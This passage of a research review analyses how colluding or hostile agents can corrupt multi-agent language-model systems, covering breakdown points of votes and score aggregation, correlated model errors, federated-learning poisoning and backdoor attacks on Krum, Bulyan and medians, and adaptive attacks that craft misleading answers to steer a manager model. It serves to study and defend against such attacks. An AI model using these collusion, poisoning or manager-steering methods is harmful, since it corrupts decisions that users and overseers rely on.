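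Other agents can't distinguish an honest mistake from a hostile vote, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts both mistaken and hostile agents as Byzantine. If Byzantine agents must make up less than half of the group, the threshold for colluders is the same as when q = 1 − p. For p = 0.7, that threshold is 0.29. It is exact for yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers are the same, and somewhat pessimistic when wrong answers differ.

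### Breakdown points for categories and rankings

The formulas assume that the attacker picks agents without regard to how they would have voted. An attacker who can choose should take the ones that would have been right. Suppose seven of ten agents would give the right answer, two would share a mistake and one would give some other answer. Each takeover then removes a right vote and adds a wrong one, so the lead of five shrinks by two each time. After three takeovers, the wrong answer wins by five votes to four. In general, the attacker needs to control a fraction of the agents equal to half the lead, (p − q)/2, which here is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for an attacker who picks without regard to votes.

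The breakdown function of Goibert and colleagues also gives half the lead when applied to a vote, because it measures an attack by the share of the input that changes. An attack on a vote either changes the winner or doesn't, so the function reduces to a single number.

Statisticians have studied breakdown for categorical data, though mostly for other problems. *Breakdown concepts for contingency tables* (Kuhnt, 2010) deals with tables of counts, and *Positive breakdown point estimation in categorical regression models* (Christmann, 1998) deals with regression. For numbers, the upper limit of one half came from translation equivariance, which doesn't apply to categorical answers because we can't add a constant to them. We can instead require that renaming the answers only renames the winner. If five agents then vote for B and five for C, the rule has no basis for choosing between them, so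 the same limit of one half applies.

For rankings, the standard consensus is the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees with the agents' rankings on the fewest pairs of items, on average. Suppose ten agents rank answers A, B and C. All of them put C last, six put A first and four put B first. An attacker can move B above A by taking over two of the agents that put A first, but needs to take over six agents to move C above either A or B. Goibert and colleagues found more generally that a ranking can be very hard to reverse even when close neighbours in it are easy to swap. They compare this to fake reviews, which can easily lift a product above its nearest competitors.

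To fix this, they allow ties in the output, and their algorithm merges items that the inputs barely distinguish. In the example, a rule that reports a tie whenever the lead is below four votes would rank A and B equally, and the attacker would need three agents to put B strictly ahead. However, the result would no longer show the honest agents' slight preference for A.

### Chance in small groups

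In a small group, the number of honest agents that are right varies from one question to the next. Take three agents that are each right with probability 0.8, independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. If one member always gives the wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, and the probability falls to 0.64, below the 0.8 of a single honest agent. With five agents, one such member lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.82. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of three with one adversary, but the agents debated before voting, so the adversary could also change honest votes.

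Suppose there are ten agents, and each honest one gives the right answer with probability 0.7, the common wrong answer with probability 0.2, and otherwise a wrong answer that no other agent gives. The table shows how often each outcome occurs, in rounded percentages.

| Colluders among ten | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 75 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 51 | 19 | 29 |
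| 4 | 22 | 24 | 54 |

Three colluders in a group of ten are below the threshold of one third, but they still make the vote wrong 29% of the time and tie it another 19%. Even two raise the share of wrong results from 2% to 14%. In a group of a thousand with 300 colluders, random variation mostly averages out and the vote is right about 99% of the time. So the threshold is a good guide for large groups, but a group of ten that must be right 95% of the time cannot tolerate even one colluder on questions like this.

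### Honest agents that make the same mistake

In practice, q depends on how often models that err give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

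We can turn such figures into a threshold using the shared-misconception rate s from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which is the probability that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. Then q is roughly (1 − p)s. If two wrong models give the same answer 60% of the time, s is at least about 0.6, because the probability of a match can't exceed the most popular wrong answer's share.

Suppose half of the honest agents are right on a question with three wrong options. If the others guess at random, q is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.25. With s = 0.6, q is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.17, as in the last row of the first table. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. That rate would make q about 0.43 and the threshold 0.06, so one colluder among ten agents would be enough. The effect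 nearly vanishes on easy questions. With p = 0.9, replacing random guessing with s = 0.87 lowers the threshold only from 0.46 to 0.45.

Models also tend to fail on the same questions, so an average p can be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were right on 290 questions and wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have made all nine wrong on fewer than one. An attacker would have to take over five models to change the result on any of the 290 questions, but the vote was already wrong on the 51 without an attack. Overall, the vote was right 72% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent voters, and barely beat the best single model. Some of the errors may be matters of opinion, since the answer key was the majority view of 100 people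 and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree.

The pattern also holds in mathematics, where there is less room for opinion. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 competition problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have returned the right answer to those problems. The typical correlation between pairs of models does not show how often all of them fail together, and a standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted less than half the observed rate.

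Researchers often summarise such correlations as an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. Kohli's nine models come out at 2.2. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges with ρ = 0.21 come out at about 3.5. This does not mean that two colluders can outvote the other eight, since the attacker still has to beat the actual count. The effective number describes how widely the honest vote swings from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that is right as

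p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For ten agents with p = 0.7, a correlation of 0.21 raises the standard deviation of that share from 14 to 25 percentage points. Adding agents would help only a little, because the standard deviation never falls below 21 points, however large the group is. Correlation therefore increases both the number of questions on which the group is nearly unanimous and hard to attack and the number on which one or two colluders decide the outcome.

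The obvious response is to use different models, since copies of one model seem to be a poor choice. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from each model tested. On a graduate-level science test, the most consistent frontier model agreed strongly with itself in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those it was wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) argues that this kind of consensus is largely mechanical for open-weight models. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, that answer will tend to win a vote over repeated draws without any further dependence between them. Whether the draws are dependent makes no difference to an attacker, because q is high either way.

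Liu's results are the strongest evidence for mixing models. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the majority answer among twelve from one model was right 37% of the time. Using agreement among several different models to choose from the same twelve answers raised this to 57%. The gain on science questions was under three percentage points. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) also found little benefit when they paired models from different families and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the activations another way.

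Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by maker. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' replies to open-ended prompts, using a measure based on how well two models' texts compress together. Groups of five that were diverse by this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for groups with equally accurate members. This improvement would raise the threshold only slightly.

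### Supermajorities and abstention

A system can also refuse to answer unless some share t of all its agents agree, where t is at least one half. If the colluders back the most common honest mistake, they need α + (1 − α)q to reach t, so the fraction that produces a wrong answer is (t − q) / (1 − q). They can prevent a right answer by keeping (1 − α)p below t, which takes any fraction above 1 − t/p. When honest agents are perfect, the two fractions are t and 1 − t, so raising t increases the fraction needed to force a wrong answer and reduces the fraction needed to block a right one by the same amount.

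| Share required | p = 0.9, q = 0.05: wrong answer | p = 0.9, q = 0.05: no right answer | p = 0.7, q = 0.2: wrong answer | p = 0.7, q = 0.2: no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 2/3 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0 |

With fairly accurate agents, a two-thirds rule raises the share of colluders needed to force a wrong answer to 65% of the group, and blocking an answer still takes about a quarter. On the harder question, 5% of the agents can block an answer, and at a required share of 0.8 the group abstains even without an attacker. Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens after the group abstains. If the question goes to a person, abstaining causes a delay, but if an agent is supposed to stop a failing machine, an abstention may be what the attacker wants.

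Tieman and Markou measured how much stricter rules hurt performance without an attack. Their results for the comparison groups of five models are given per 100 questions, averaged over ten benchmarks.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 76.8 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| 3 of 5 agree | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| 4 of 5 agree | 51.8 | 5.7 | 42.5 |
| 5 of 5 agree | 28.2 | 1.9 | 70.0 |

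Each additional vote required gives up more right answers for each wrong one avoided. The loss is almost three right answers when going from three votes to four, and about six when going from four to five. Results were worse than average on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the three-vote rule returned 47 wrong answers and 12 right ones per 100 questions. An attacker there would hardly need to do anything. Under the five-vote rule, a single colluder can stop the group from ever answering, and under the four-vote rule, it can prevent an answer unless all four honest models agree.

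No agreement requirement can catch a mistake that every agent makes. In Liu's panels of four different models, all four gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the graduate-level science questions and 14% of the questions on a broad knowledge test. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested copies of a single model in *Unanimously Wrong*, drawing eight answers to each question on a medical exam from a small open model. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

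Their system therefore uses signals other than the vote count to decide when to abstain. It retrieves documents with evidence against the unanimous answer, asks the model again eight times, and checks whether the reasons behind the original eight answers support one another. Depending on the test, the counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of wrong answers and 3% to 6% of right ones. By abstaining when these signals were weak, the system lowered the error rate on unanimous medical exam answers from 13.4% to 9.0%, but it answered only a little over half of those questions.

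## How can colluders succeed while staying below the breakdown point?

The breakdown point is the smallest share of colluders that can push a result as far as they like. A smaller group can still push it some distance, which may be enough for their purpose. Most research on such attacks comes from federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones or hospital computers, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the devices compute updates from their own data, and the server combines the updates with an aggregation rule.

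The devices correspond to agents, and the rule may be a median, a trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers badly damaged training under all of these rules while controlling fewer than half of the devices, and often only a fifth. Most of these attacks would work on any rule that combines numbers.

### One large error or many small ones

Rules such as Krum compare whole vectors by distance, so if the vectors have enough coordinates, a colluder can hide a large error in a single coordinate. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, describes an attack that does this. The attacker averages the honest vectors and adds an error to one coordinate, making the error as large as possible while the rule still selects the vector.

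In one experiment, 27 of 57 devices colluded while the group trained a model to read handwritten digits. They attacked only during the first 50 rounds, but under Krum the model was still useless after 1,000. The same happened under the medoid, a relative of the geometric median that returns the input with the smallest total distance to the others. Bulyan was designed in response, and with 9 colluders among 39 devices, the model trained as well as if the server had averaged only the honest updates.

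Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, got around Bulyan by doing the reverse and making a small error on every coordinate. All the colluders send the same vector, v = μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values on each coordinate. To choose z, the attacker works out how many honest devices must lie beyond v for v to become the median. With n devices and f colluders, this number is

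s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

and the permitted shift is

z = Φ⁻¹((n − s)/n),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With 24 colluders among 50 devices, s is 2, the share is 0.96 and z is 1.75. If two honest devices happen to lie further out than that, they and the colluders make up a majority, and the median is v.

The formula somewhat overstates the shift available to the attacker. Only the 26 honest devices can have values beyond v, so the share should be 24/26, which gives a shift of about 1.43 standard deviations. For four colluders in a group of ten, the formula gives 0.84 standard deviations, while the corrected share gives 0.43.

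The colluders don't need to see anyone else's updates, because they can estimate μ and σ from their own ordinary data. Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a fifth of the devices colluding and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. In relative terms, the attack cut this by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean. One standard deviation is about twice what the formula permits for that share of colluders, so they evidently don't have to fully control the median.

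Bulyan suffered more than the trimmed mean because its first stage keeps only n − 2f of the vectors. If the colluders make up a quarter of the devices and all their vectors pass that stage, they supply nearly half of the vectors that remain.

The plain average lost the least, at 28%. Averaging dilutes a small shift. If 24% of the devices move by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. But a server can't rely on averaging, because a single colluder can ruin the mean by sending an enormous value. The attacker could have one colluder do that while the others carry out the subtler attack.

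An attacker with a narrower aim can succeed with even smaller shifts. Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor, which makes the model misread any image that carries a small pattern in one corner. On handwritten digits, with 24% of the devices colluding and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the model misread every image with the pattern under both Krum and the trimmed mean. Its accuracy on other images fell by less than one percentage point, which would have given little sign of an attack.

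NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, but according to the published meta-review, the paper needed a clearer account of the attacker because some of the rules may still be robust in the setting their designers had in mind. This criticism is fair. The proofs for Krum, for example, assume that honest updates are not too noisy, and the attack works best when they are noisy.

### Turning the average around

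In training, the direction of an update matters more than its exact length. A small step improves the model if the combined update points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, meaning that their inner product is positive, and makes it worse if the angle is more than 90 degrees. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that a bound on the distance between the update and the gradient does not guarantee a positive inner product. As training nears its end, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in the honest updates remains, so an error of a fixed size eventually exceeds the gradient.

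In one example with five devices, three honest devices send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two colluders send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. This is within the range of the honest values, as the theory guarantees, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, so it moves the model in the wrong direction.

Colluders need a different attack against Krum, because it rejects remote values. Suppose six honest devices send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three colluders all send −0.1. Three colluders in nine is within the limit of Krum's proof. Krum adds up each value's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and returns the value with the lowest total. For a colluder, two of those neighbours are identical copies at distance zero, and the total is 0.0244. The lowest honest total is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest average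 is about 0.22.

In experiments with 25 devices, Xie and colleagues used 12 colluders against the median and 11 against Krum, the most each rule should tolerate in theory, and training failed in both cases. Krum withstood long reversed vectors but failed against short ones. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed vector, but they scaled it to a large length, which is probably why they missed the weakness.

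*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives one formula for both 2019 attacks. Every colluder sends ḡ + ζa, where ḡ estimates the honest average, a is a direction and ζ sets the size of the push. In the attack of Baruch and colleagues, a is the negative of the standard deviation on each coordinate. In the reversal, a is −ḡ, so with ζ = 1.1 the colluders send −0.1ḡ, a short vector pointing opposite to the estimated average.

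### Searching for the best attack on a known rule

Both of these attacks follow a recipe. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead treated the choice of messages as an optimisation problem. If w is the model the server would produce without an attack, w′ the model it produces with one, and s a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter was about to rise or fall, the attacker solves

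maximise sᵀ(w − w′)

over everything the colluders could send. In words, the attacker pushes each parameter as far as possible against the way it was going. The attacker repeats the calculation in every round and has to know the rule to carry it out, though attacks computed for one rule also did some damage to others.

To attack Krum, Fang and colleagues fix a direction and search for the largest step at which Krum still selects one colluder's vector. The other colluders place their vectors nearby to make Krum more likely to select it. Attacking the trimmed mean requires no search. They proved that the best attack on each parameter is to put all the colluders' values above the highest honest value, or all of them below the lowest. The distance beyond the honest values doesn't affect the result, so the colluders can stay close to them and attract less suspicion.

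The next table gives the share of handwritten digits that a neural network misread when 20 of 100 devices colluded.

| Rule | No attack | Random values | Attacker sees only its own devices | Attacker sees every device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Random values had no effect, so a test that used only those would have made all three rules look safe. Seeing every honest update helped the attacker less than one might expect, at least against Krum and the median. Fang and colleagues tried a defence in which the server checked each update against a small dataset of its own and discarded those that increased the error most. This sometimes stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but did not stop the one designed for Krum. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr,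 2021) presented a general framework for such attacks, in which the attacker looks for the most harmful update that the rule will still accept.

### Small biases over many rounds

Colluders can succeed by introducing a bias too small to notice in any one round, because it can add up over the thousands of rounds in a training run. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this defeats every aggregation rule without a memory. For any such rule, there are problems on which the final error is at least of the order of δσ²/μ, however long training continues. Here δ is the colluding fraction, σ² is the variance of the honest updates and μ measures how sharply the objective curves around its best point. Medians, trimmed means, Krum and Bulyan don't track which device sent each update from round to round, so they can't detect that the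 same devices push in the same direction every time.

One defense combines momentum with clipping. With momentum, each device sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. Honest noise is independent from round to round, so averaging partly cancels it but leaves a consistent shift intact. Suppose the colluders shift their gradients by half a standard deviation of the honest noise, which is too little to detect in a single round. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the honest noise to a tenth of its size, so the same shift is now five standard deviations. To stay hidden, the colluders must use a smaller shift, which does less damage.

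The clipping rule starts from the previous round's result v and computes

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Each input xᵢ moves the result towards itself by at most τ/n in one step, and this limit applies to colluders too. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 devices, with 5 colluding in the attack of Baruch and colleagues and 11 in the reversal. Momentum helped nearly every rule, and clipping with momentum was nearly as accurate as training without an attack. Their proof for clipping covers colluding fractions only up to a tenth, though they expected a more careful analysis to raise this limit.

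The defence depends on fixed identities. If the attacker can corrupt a different set of devices in each round, a device's history can't be used to identify corrupted devices, and the impossibility result also applies to methods with a memory. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presented a counterattack aimed at centred clipping.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that some of these rules fail even without an attacker. When honest values are skewed, the median and the mean differ. For one distribution in their paper, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and more data doesn't close the gap. In an experiment with 16 honest devices and a dataset where some digits were much more common than others, the median and the geometric median learned only the two most common digits, which capped accuracy at 75%. They trace this to the rules' origins in classical robust statistics,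 which aimed for a high breakdown point and required only that the output stay finite, whatever its quality.

Mixing, the method of Allouah and colleagues that replaces each input with an average of its nearest neighbours, deals with honest devices that hold different kinds of data. In training without random sampling, Allouah and colleagues proved that the squared length of the gradient where training ends is at most

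4κG² + (a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T),

where G² bounds the disagreement among honest devices, κ is the rule's robustness coefficient and T is the number of rounds. Patience removes the second term but not the first. Mixing reduces κ to the order of f/n, and no method can do better than that in general. Some damage therefore remains for as long as honest participants disagree, and it grows with their disagreement.

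### Are the attacks realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that most of this research assumes far too many colluders. Papers on attacks assume the attacker controls up to 25% of the devices, and papers on defences assume up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

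They repeated the attacks, and some stronger ones they designed, with shares of colluding devices they considered practical. When one device in a thousand trained on false data, accuracy on a set of handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 81.4%, even though the server used a plain average. When the server used any of several simple defences, such as a cap on the length of each update, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of devices colluded. They concluded that elaborate rules add little in practice. Some of these rules also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With 1,000 devices holding different data, Krum reached 46.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for the plain average.

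The case for simple defences is much stronger than their case for the plain average, which seems overstated. When the colluders sent false updates directly, one device in ten thousand was enough to lower the same accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%.

Researchers are still publishing both attacks and defences. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust rules in which the compromised devices don't need to collude, and *EnCAgg* (2026) presents a defence that sorts updates into clusters to resist attackers who change their behaviour over time. The disagreement about what share of compromised devices is realistic is more about cost than mathematics. The simple defences work when the share is 1%, but at 20% or more, an attacker who knows the rule can do serious harm under most of the rules described here.

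A group of ten agents is on the wrong side of that divide, since a single colluder is already 10% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues also discuss groups of up to a hundred banks or hospitals. They found false training data completely ineffective in these groups, and they expect few direct attacks on the updates because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That reasoning may hold for ten agents that one company runs itself, but it doesn't hold for agents from an unvetted third party or agents that read web pages an attacker can edit.

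### Two colluders among eight evaluators

The same methods work without optimisation on a group of agents that scores answers. Suppose eight evaluators score two answers from 0 to 20. The six honest ones give answer A 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, and answer B 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, so A leads by 14.5 to 13.5. The two colluders each give A a 12 and B a 16, which puts B ahead. Honest evaluators gave those same scores, so a filter that removes outlying scores won't catch the colluders.

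| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest scores only, mean or median | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Median of all eight | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped per side | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Plain mean of all eight | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Mixing, then the median | 13.0 to 13.3 | 14.7 to 15.0 |

B wins under every rule. The median of eight scores tolerates three colluders, so two are below its breakdown point, and dropping two scores per side is the right setting for two colluders. Mixing makes the result worse because the low scores for A and the high scores for B are already the densest part of each list (the exact figure depends on how the program breaks ties). Scores of 0 and 20 would have produced the same two medians, so the colluders lose no influence over the median by staying in the honest range. Even one colluder would have made both medians 14, although the plain mean would still have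 favoured A.

As the theory predicts, the median moved by one point for each answer and stayed well inside the honest range. If the system reported the scores, the user would see 13.5 instead of the correct 14.5, a small error. But the system returns whichever answer scores higher, so small errors changed the decision. If a rule can be wrong by up to e points on each answer, the choice is safe only when the honest lead is more than 2e. Here e is 1, so A needed a lead of more than two points, but its lead was only one point.

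A better rule of the same kind won't remove the problem. The coefficient κ of Allouah and colleagues can't be lower than f/(n − 2f), which is 1/2 for two colluders in eight. When the honest scores for each answer have a variance of about 2.9, as they do here, no rule can guarantee an error below √(2.9/2), or about 1.2 points, which is more than the median's error in this example.

Keeping track of who gave which score can help. If the honest evaluators differ only in how strict they are, and each gives A one point more than B, then six evaluators prefer A and two prefer B. A simple vote picks A, and so does the median of the differences. The attack succeeded only because the system combined the scores for each answer separately, which discarded the record of who gave which score.

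But suppose the honest evaluators disagree, with one giving A 17 and B 11, the next giving 16 and 12, and so on down to 12 and 16. The last honest report is then identical to the colluders' reports. The same eight reports would also arise if the two evaluators most favourable to A were the colluders. The honest averages would then be 13 for A and 15 for B, so B ought to win. No rule based only on the reports can pick the right winner in both cases.

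The system can at least detect that it is in this position. If up to two of the eight scores for each answer may be false, the honest median for A lies somewhere between 12.5 and 14.5, and B's lies between 13.5 and 15.5. These ranges overlap, so the scores don't show which honest median is higher, and the system could ask more evaluators or a person. But as with supermajority votes, colluders who can't choose the winner can often still prevent a decision.

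### From training rounds to single decisions

Federated learning combines updates over thousands of rounds, while a group of agents may choose a contractor or approve a payment only once. A single decision gives the attacker no time to build up small biases, but the defender loses more. Momentum needs a history, so it can't help when there is only one round. In federated learning, later honest rounds can often repair a bad update, although the model that went through 50 bad rounds never recovered. A payment to the wrong account may be final. In the example, the colluders needed to shift the result by only one point in one decision.

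When the same evaluators score many answers, a defender can track their scores over time. An evaluator that always favours one supplier by half a standard deviation will stand out after a hundred comparisons, just as a consistently biased device does. This requires lasting identities, which agents often lack because a system can start a fresh copy for each task. An attacker can also have its evaluators score honestly until a decision is worth corrupting. That would waste most of the attack in federated learning, where one round in thousands matters little, but with agents the attacker may only care about one decision.

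The assumption about honest noise also fits agents poorly. If devices draw their data at random from the same source, their errors are independent and cancel over time. But language models share many of their mistakes, so a history of disagreement with the group can single out the one evaluator that was right. Similarly, Brito and Baquero (2026) point out in *When Latent Agents Lie* that when agents each hold a different piece of evidence, an honest agent may look like an outlier because it knows something the others don't.

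Five scores also give colluders much less room to hide than a million parameters do. But some newer systems let agents exchange their internal states instead of text, and these states have very many dimensions. Brito and Baquero studied such a system, in which specialist agents pass a coordinator the numbers their models computed while reading the evidence, along with a short written statement. Checking the statements can't detect false states, because a plausible statement can accompany a false state. A filter that rejected states of unusual size stopped crude attacks, but it didn't stop an adaptive attacker with full access to the coordinator's model, who kept the false states at a normal size. On 65 questions, this attack reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 0.323 to 0.077, and the filter detected nothing.

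A filter trained to recognise false states did no better against an adaptive attacker than discarding states at random. A cryptographic seal on each state detected all 295 cases of tampering on the way to the coordinator and accepted all 774 genuine states, but it does not protect against a colluding agent, which can seal its own false state.

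## What do adaptive attacks do to systems that combine written answers?

Most groups of language model agents exchange ordinary text, so an attacker has to search for the most harmful message instead of calculating it. Wang and colleagues tested how well this search works with two colluders in a group of ten, then designed a rule to resist it.

### The experiment

The tasks covered education, finance, healthcare, law and news, the same five areas as the TAMAS benchmark of Kavathekar and colleagues. The TAMAS tasks are open-ended and have no answer key, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, write new tasks with reference solutions. A second model, Claude Opus 5, checked the solutions, and the researchers kept 100 tasks per area with confirmed solutions.

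In each area, the manager agent directed four groups of ten, and every agent ran on a model picked at random from six. The two colluders made up 20% of their group but only 5% of the forty agents under the manager. They could corrupt only their own group's subtasks, so an attack succeeded only if the manager carried the error into the final solution.

The search runs for fifteen rounds. In each round, one model drafts or revises answers for the two colluders, a private copy of the system combines them with honest answers, and another model grades the result and suggests changes. An attacker who can't see the honest answers uses their own agents to generate substitutes, and an attacker who doesn't know the rule or the manager's model tries several likely ones.

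GPT-5.6-Sol then compared the system's final solution with the reference. An untargeted attack succeeded if the solution contained a substantive error, and a targeted attack succeeded if the solution matched the one the attacker had chosen. The table gives the success rates against DecentLLMs, averaged over the five areas. In DecentLLMs, which Jo designed, evaluator agents score every answer and the system combines their scores using the geometric median.

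| What the attacker knows | Any wrong solution | The attacker's chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own two agents | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The manager's model | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| The manager's model and the honest answers | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| The manager's model and the rule | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Untargeted attacks succeeded at similar rates across areas, from 0.90 to 0.94 with full knowledge and from 0.47 to 0.54 with none. Knowing the rule made by far the largest difference, while seeing the honest answers added little. Fang and colleagues found something similar when they attacked Krum and the median in federated learning. Keeping the rule secret therefore gives a developer some protection, but the attack still succeeds about half the time.

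The attack still works when the attacker guesses the wrong rule. When Wang and colleagues prepared answers for one rule and used them against another, untargeted success against the existing rules ranged from 0.43 to 0.94. Success was highest when the two rules were similar, such as two kinds of summary.

Three scripted attacks, one adapted from TAMAS, had untargeted success rates between 0.05 and 0.15 against DecentLLMs. A developer who tested only those would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about ten. With no attacker, the judge found no substantive errors in DecentLLMs' solutions, so all of these failures were due to the attacks.

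GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the tasks and reference solutions, drafted and graded the hostile answers, and judged the outcome, so it may have missed errors that it tends to make itself. But a rise from 0 to 0.9 is too large for occasional misjudgements to explain.

### When a model writes the summary

The simplest way to combine ten written answers is to ask the manager's model to summarise them. The model then determines how much each answer counts, whereas the designer fixes this in an average. A colluder's wording can therefore affect how much its own answer counts. Nothing in the design stops a single answer from deciding the result, so we can't assume a breakdown point above 1/10.

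Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured how much a single dishonest agent can harm such a system. They arranged seven agents in three layers. Three agents wrote answers, three more read these and wrote improved ones, and the last combined the improved answers. On a multiple-choice reading test, the last agent could not see the passage and had to rely on the others' arguments. When each of the other agents had only part of the passage, the group reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for the last agent's model working alone. One agent in the second layer that argued for a wrong option and against the right one cut the group's accuracy to 44.3%.

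The reading test probably overstates the danger, because the last agent could not check the arguments. But on open-ended questions, where the last agent did not have this limitation, a single dishonest agent still cancelled the benefit of using several agents. A judge model preferred the group's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time without the dishonest agent and 37.9% of the time with it. These dishonest agents followed fixed instructions and did not search for better wording.

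A larger model in the last position helped, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters made only a small difference. Wolf and colleagues found that three dishonest agents did more harm in the first layer than in the second, apparently because those in the second layer read honest answers first and then argued less convincingly for the false one. When the dishonest agents in the second layer had to ignore what they read, they did more harm than those in the first. The fraction f/n was the same in all of these cases.

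Against a searching attacker, summaries did even worse than DecentLLMs. With full knowledge, untargeted attacks in Wang and colleagues' experiments succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. With no knowledge, they still succeeded on 61% of the news tasks, and the attacker got exactly the false solution it wanted on 49%. (A rule that returned the answer whose agent reported the most confidence did no better, with success rates up to 1.00.)

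Filtering the answers before summarising them helped only a little. Wang and colleagues discarded any answer flagged by a detector of hidden instructions. The attacker's success rate fell to between 0.44 and 0.51 for an attacker with no knowledge, but with full knowledge it was still 0.94 on the education tasks. Some hostile answers tried to instruct the manager, but others contained only plausible false reasoning, which gives such a detector little to flag.

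Scripted attacks succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time against summaries and about 10% of the time against DecentLLMs, which has evaluators score the answers. DecentLLMs loses most of this advantage against the adaptive attacker with full knowledge.

### Why the geometric median didn't help

DecentLLMs failed when a fifth of the group colluded, although the geometric median it uses has a breakdown point of one half. The median protects only against corrupt evaluators, and in these experiments every evaluator was honest. The colluders were workers whose answers misled the evaluators.

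Suppose each of eight honest evaluators gives the best honest answer about 80 points out of 100 and a colluder's answer about 85. The colluder's answer then wins under the mean, the median and the geometric median. Robust rules discount scores that disagree with the majority, so they don't help when the evaluators agree.

The definition of the breakdown point counts every input that the attacker changes, by whatever means. A worker whose answer misleads all eight evaluators therefore changes all eight of that answer's scores without controlling any of them. Similarly, the poisoned web page turns six agents into colluders at once.

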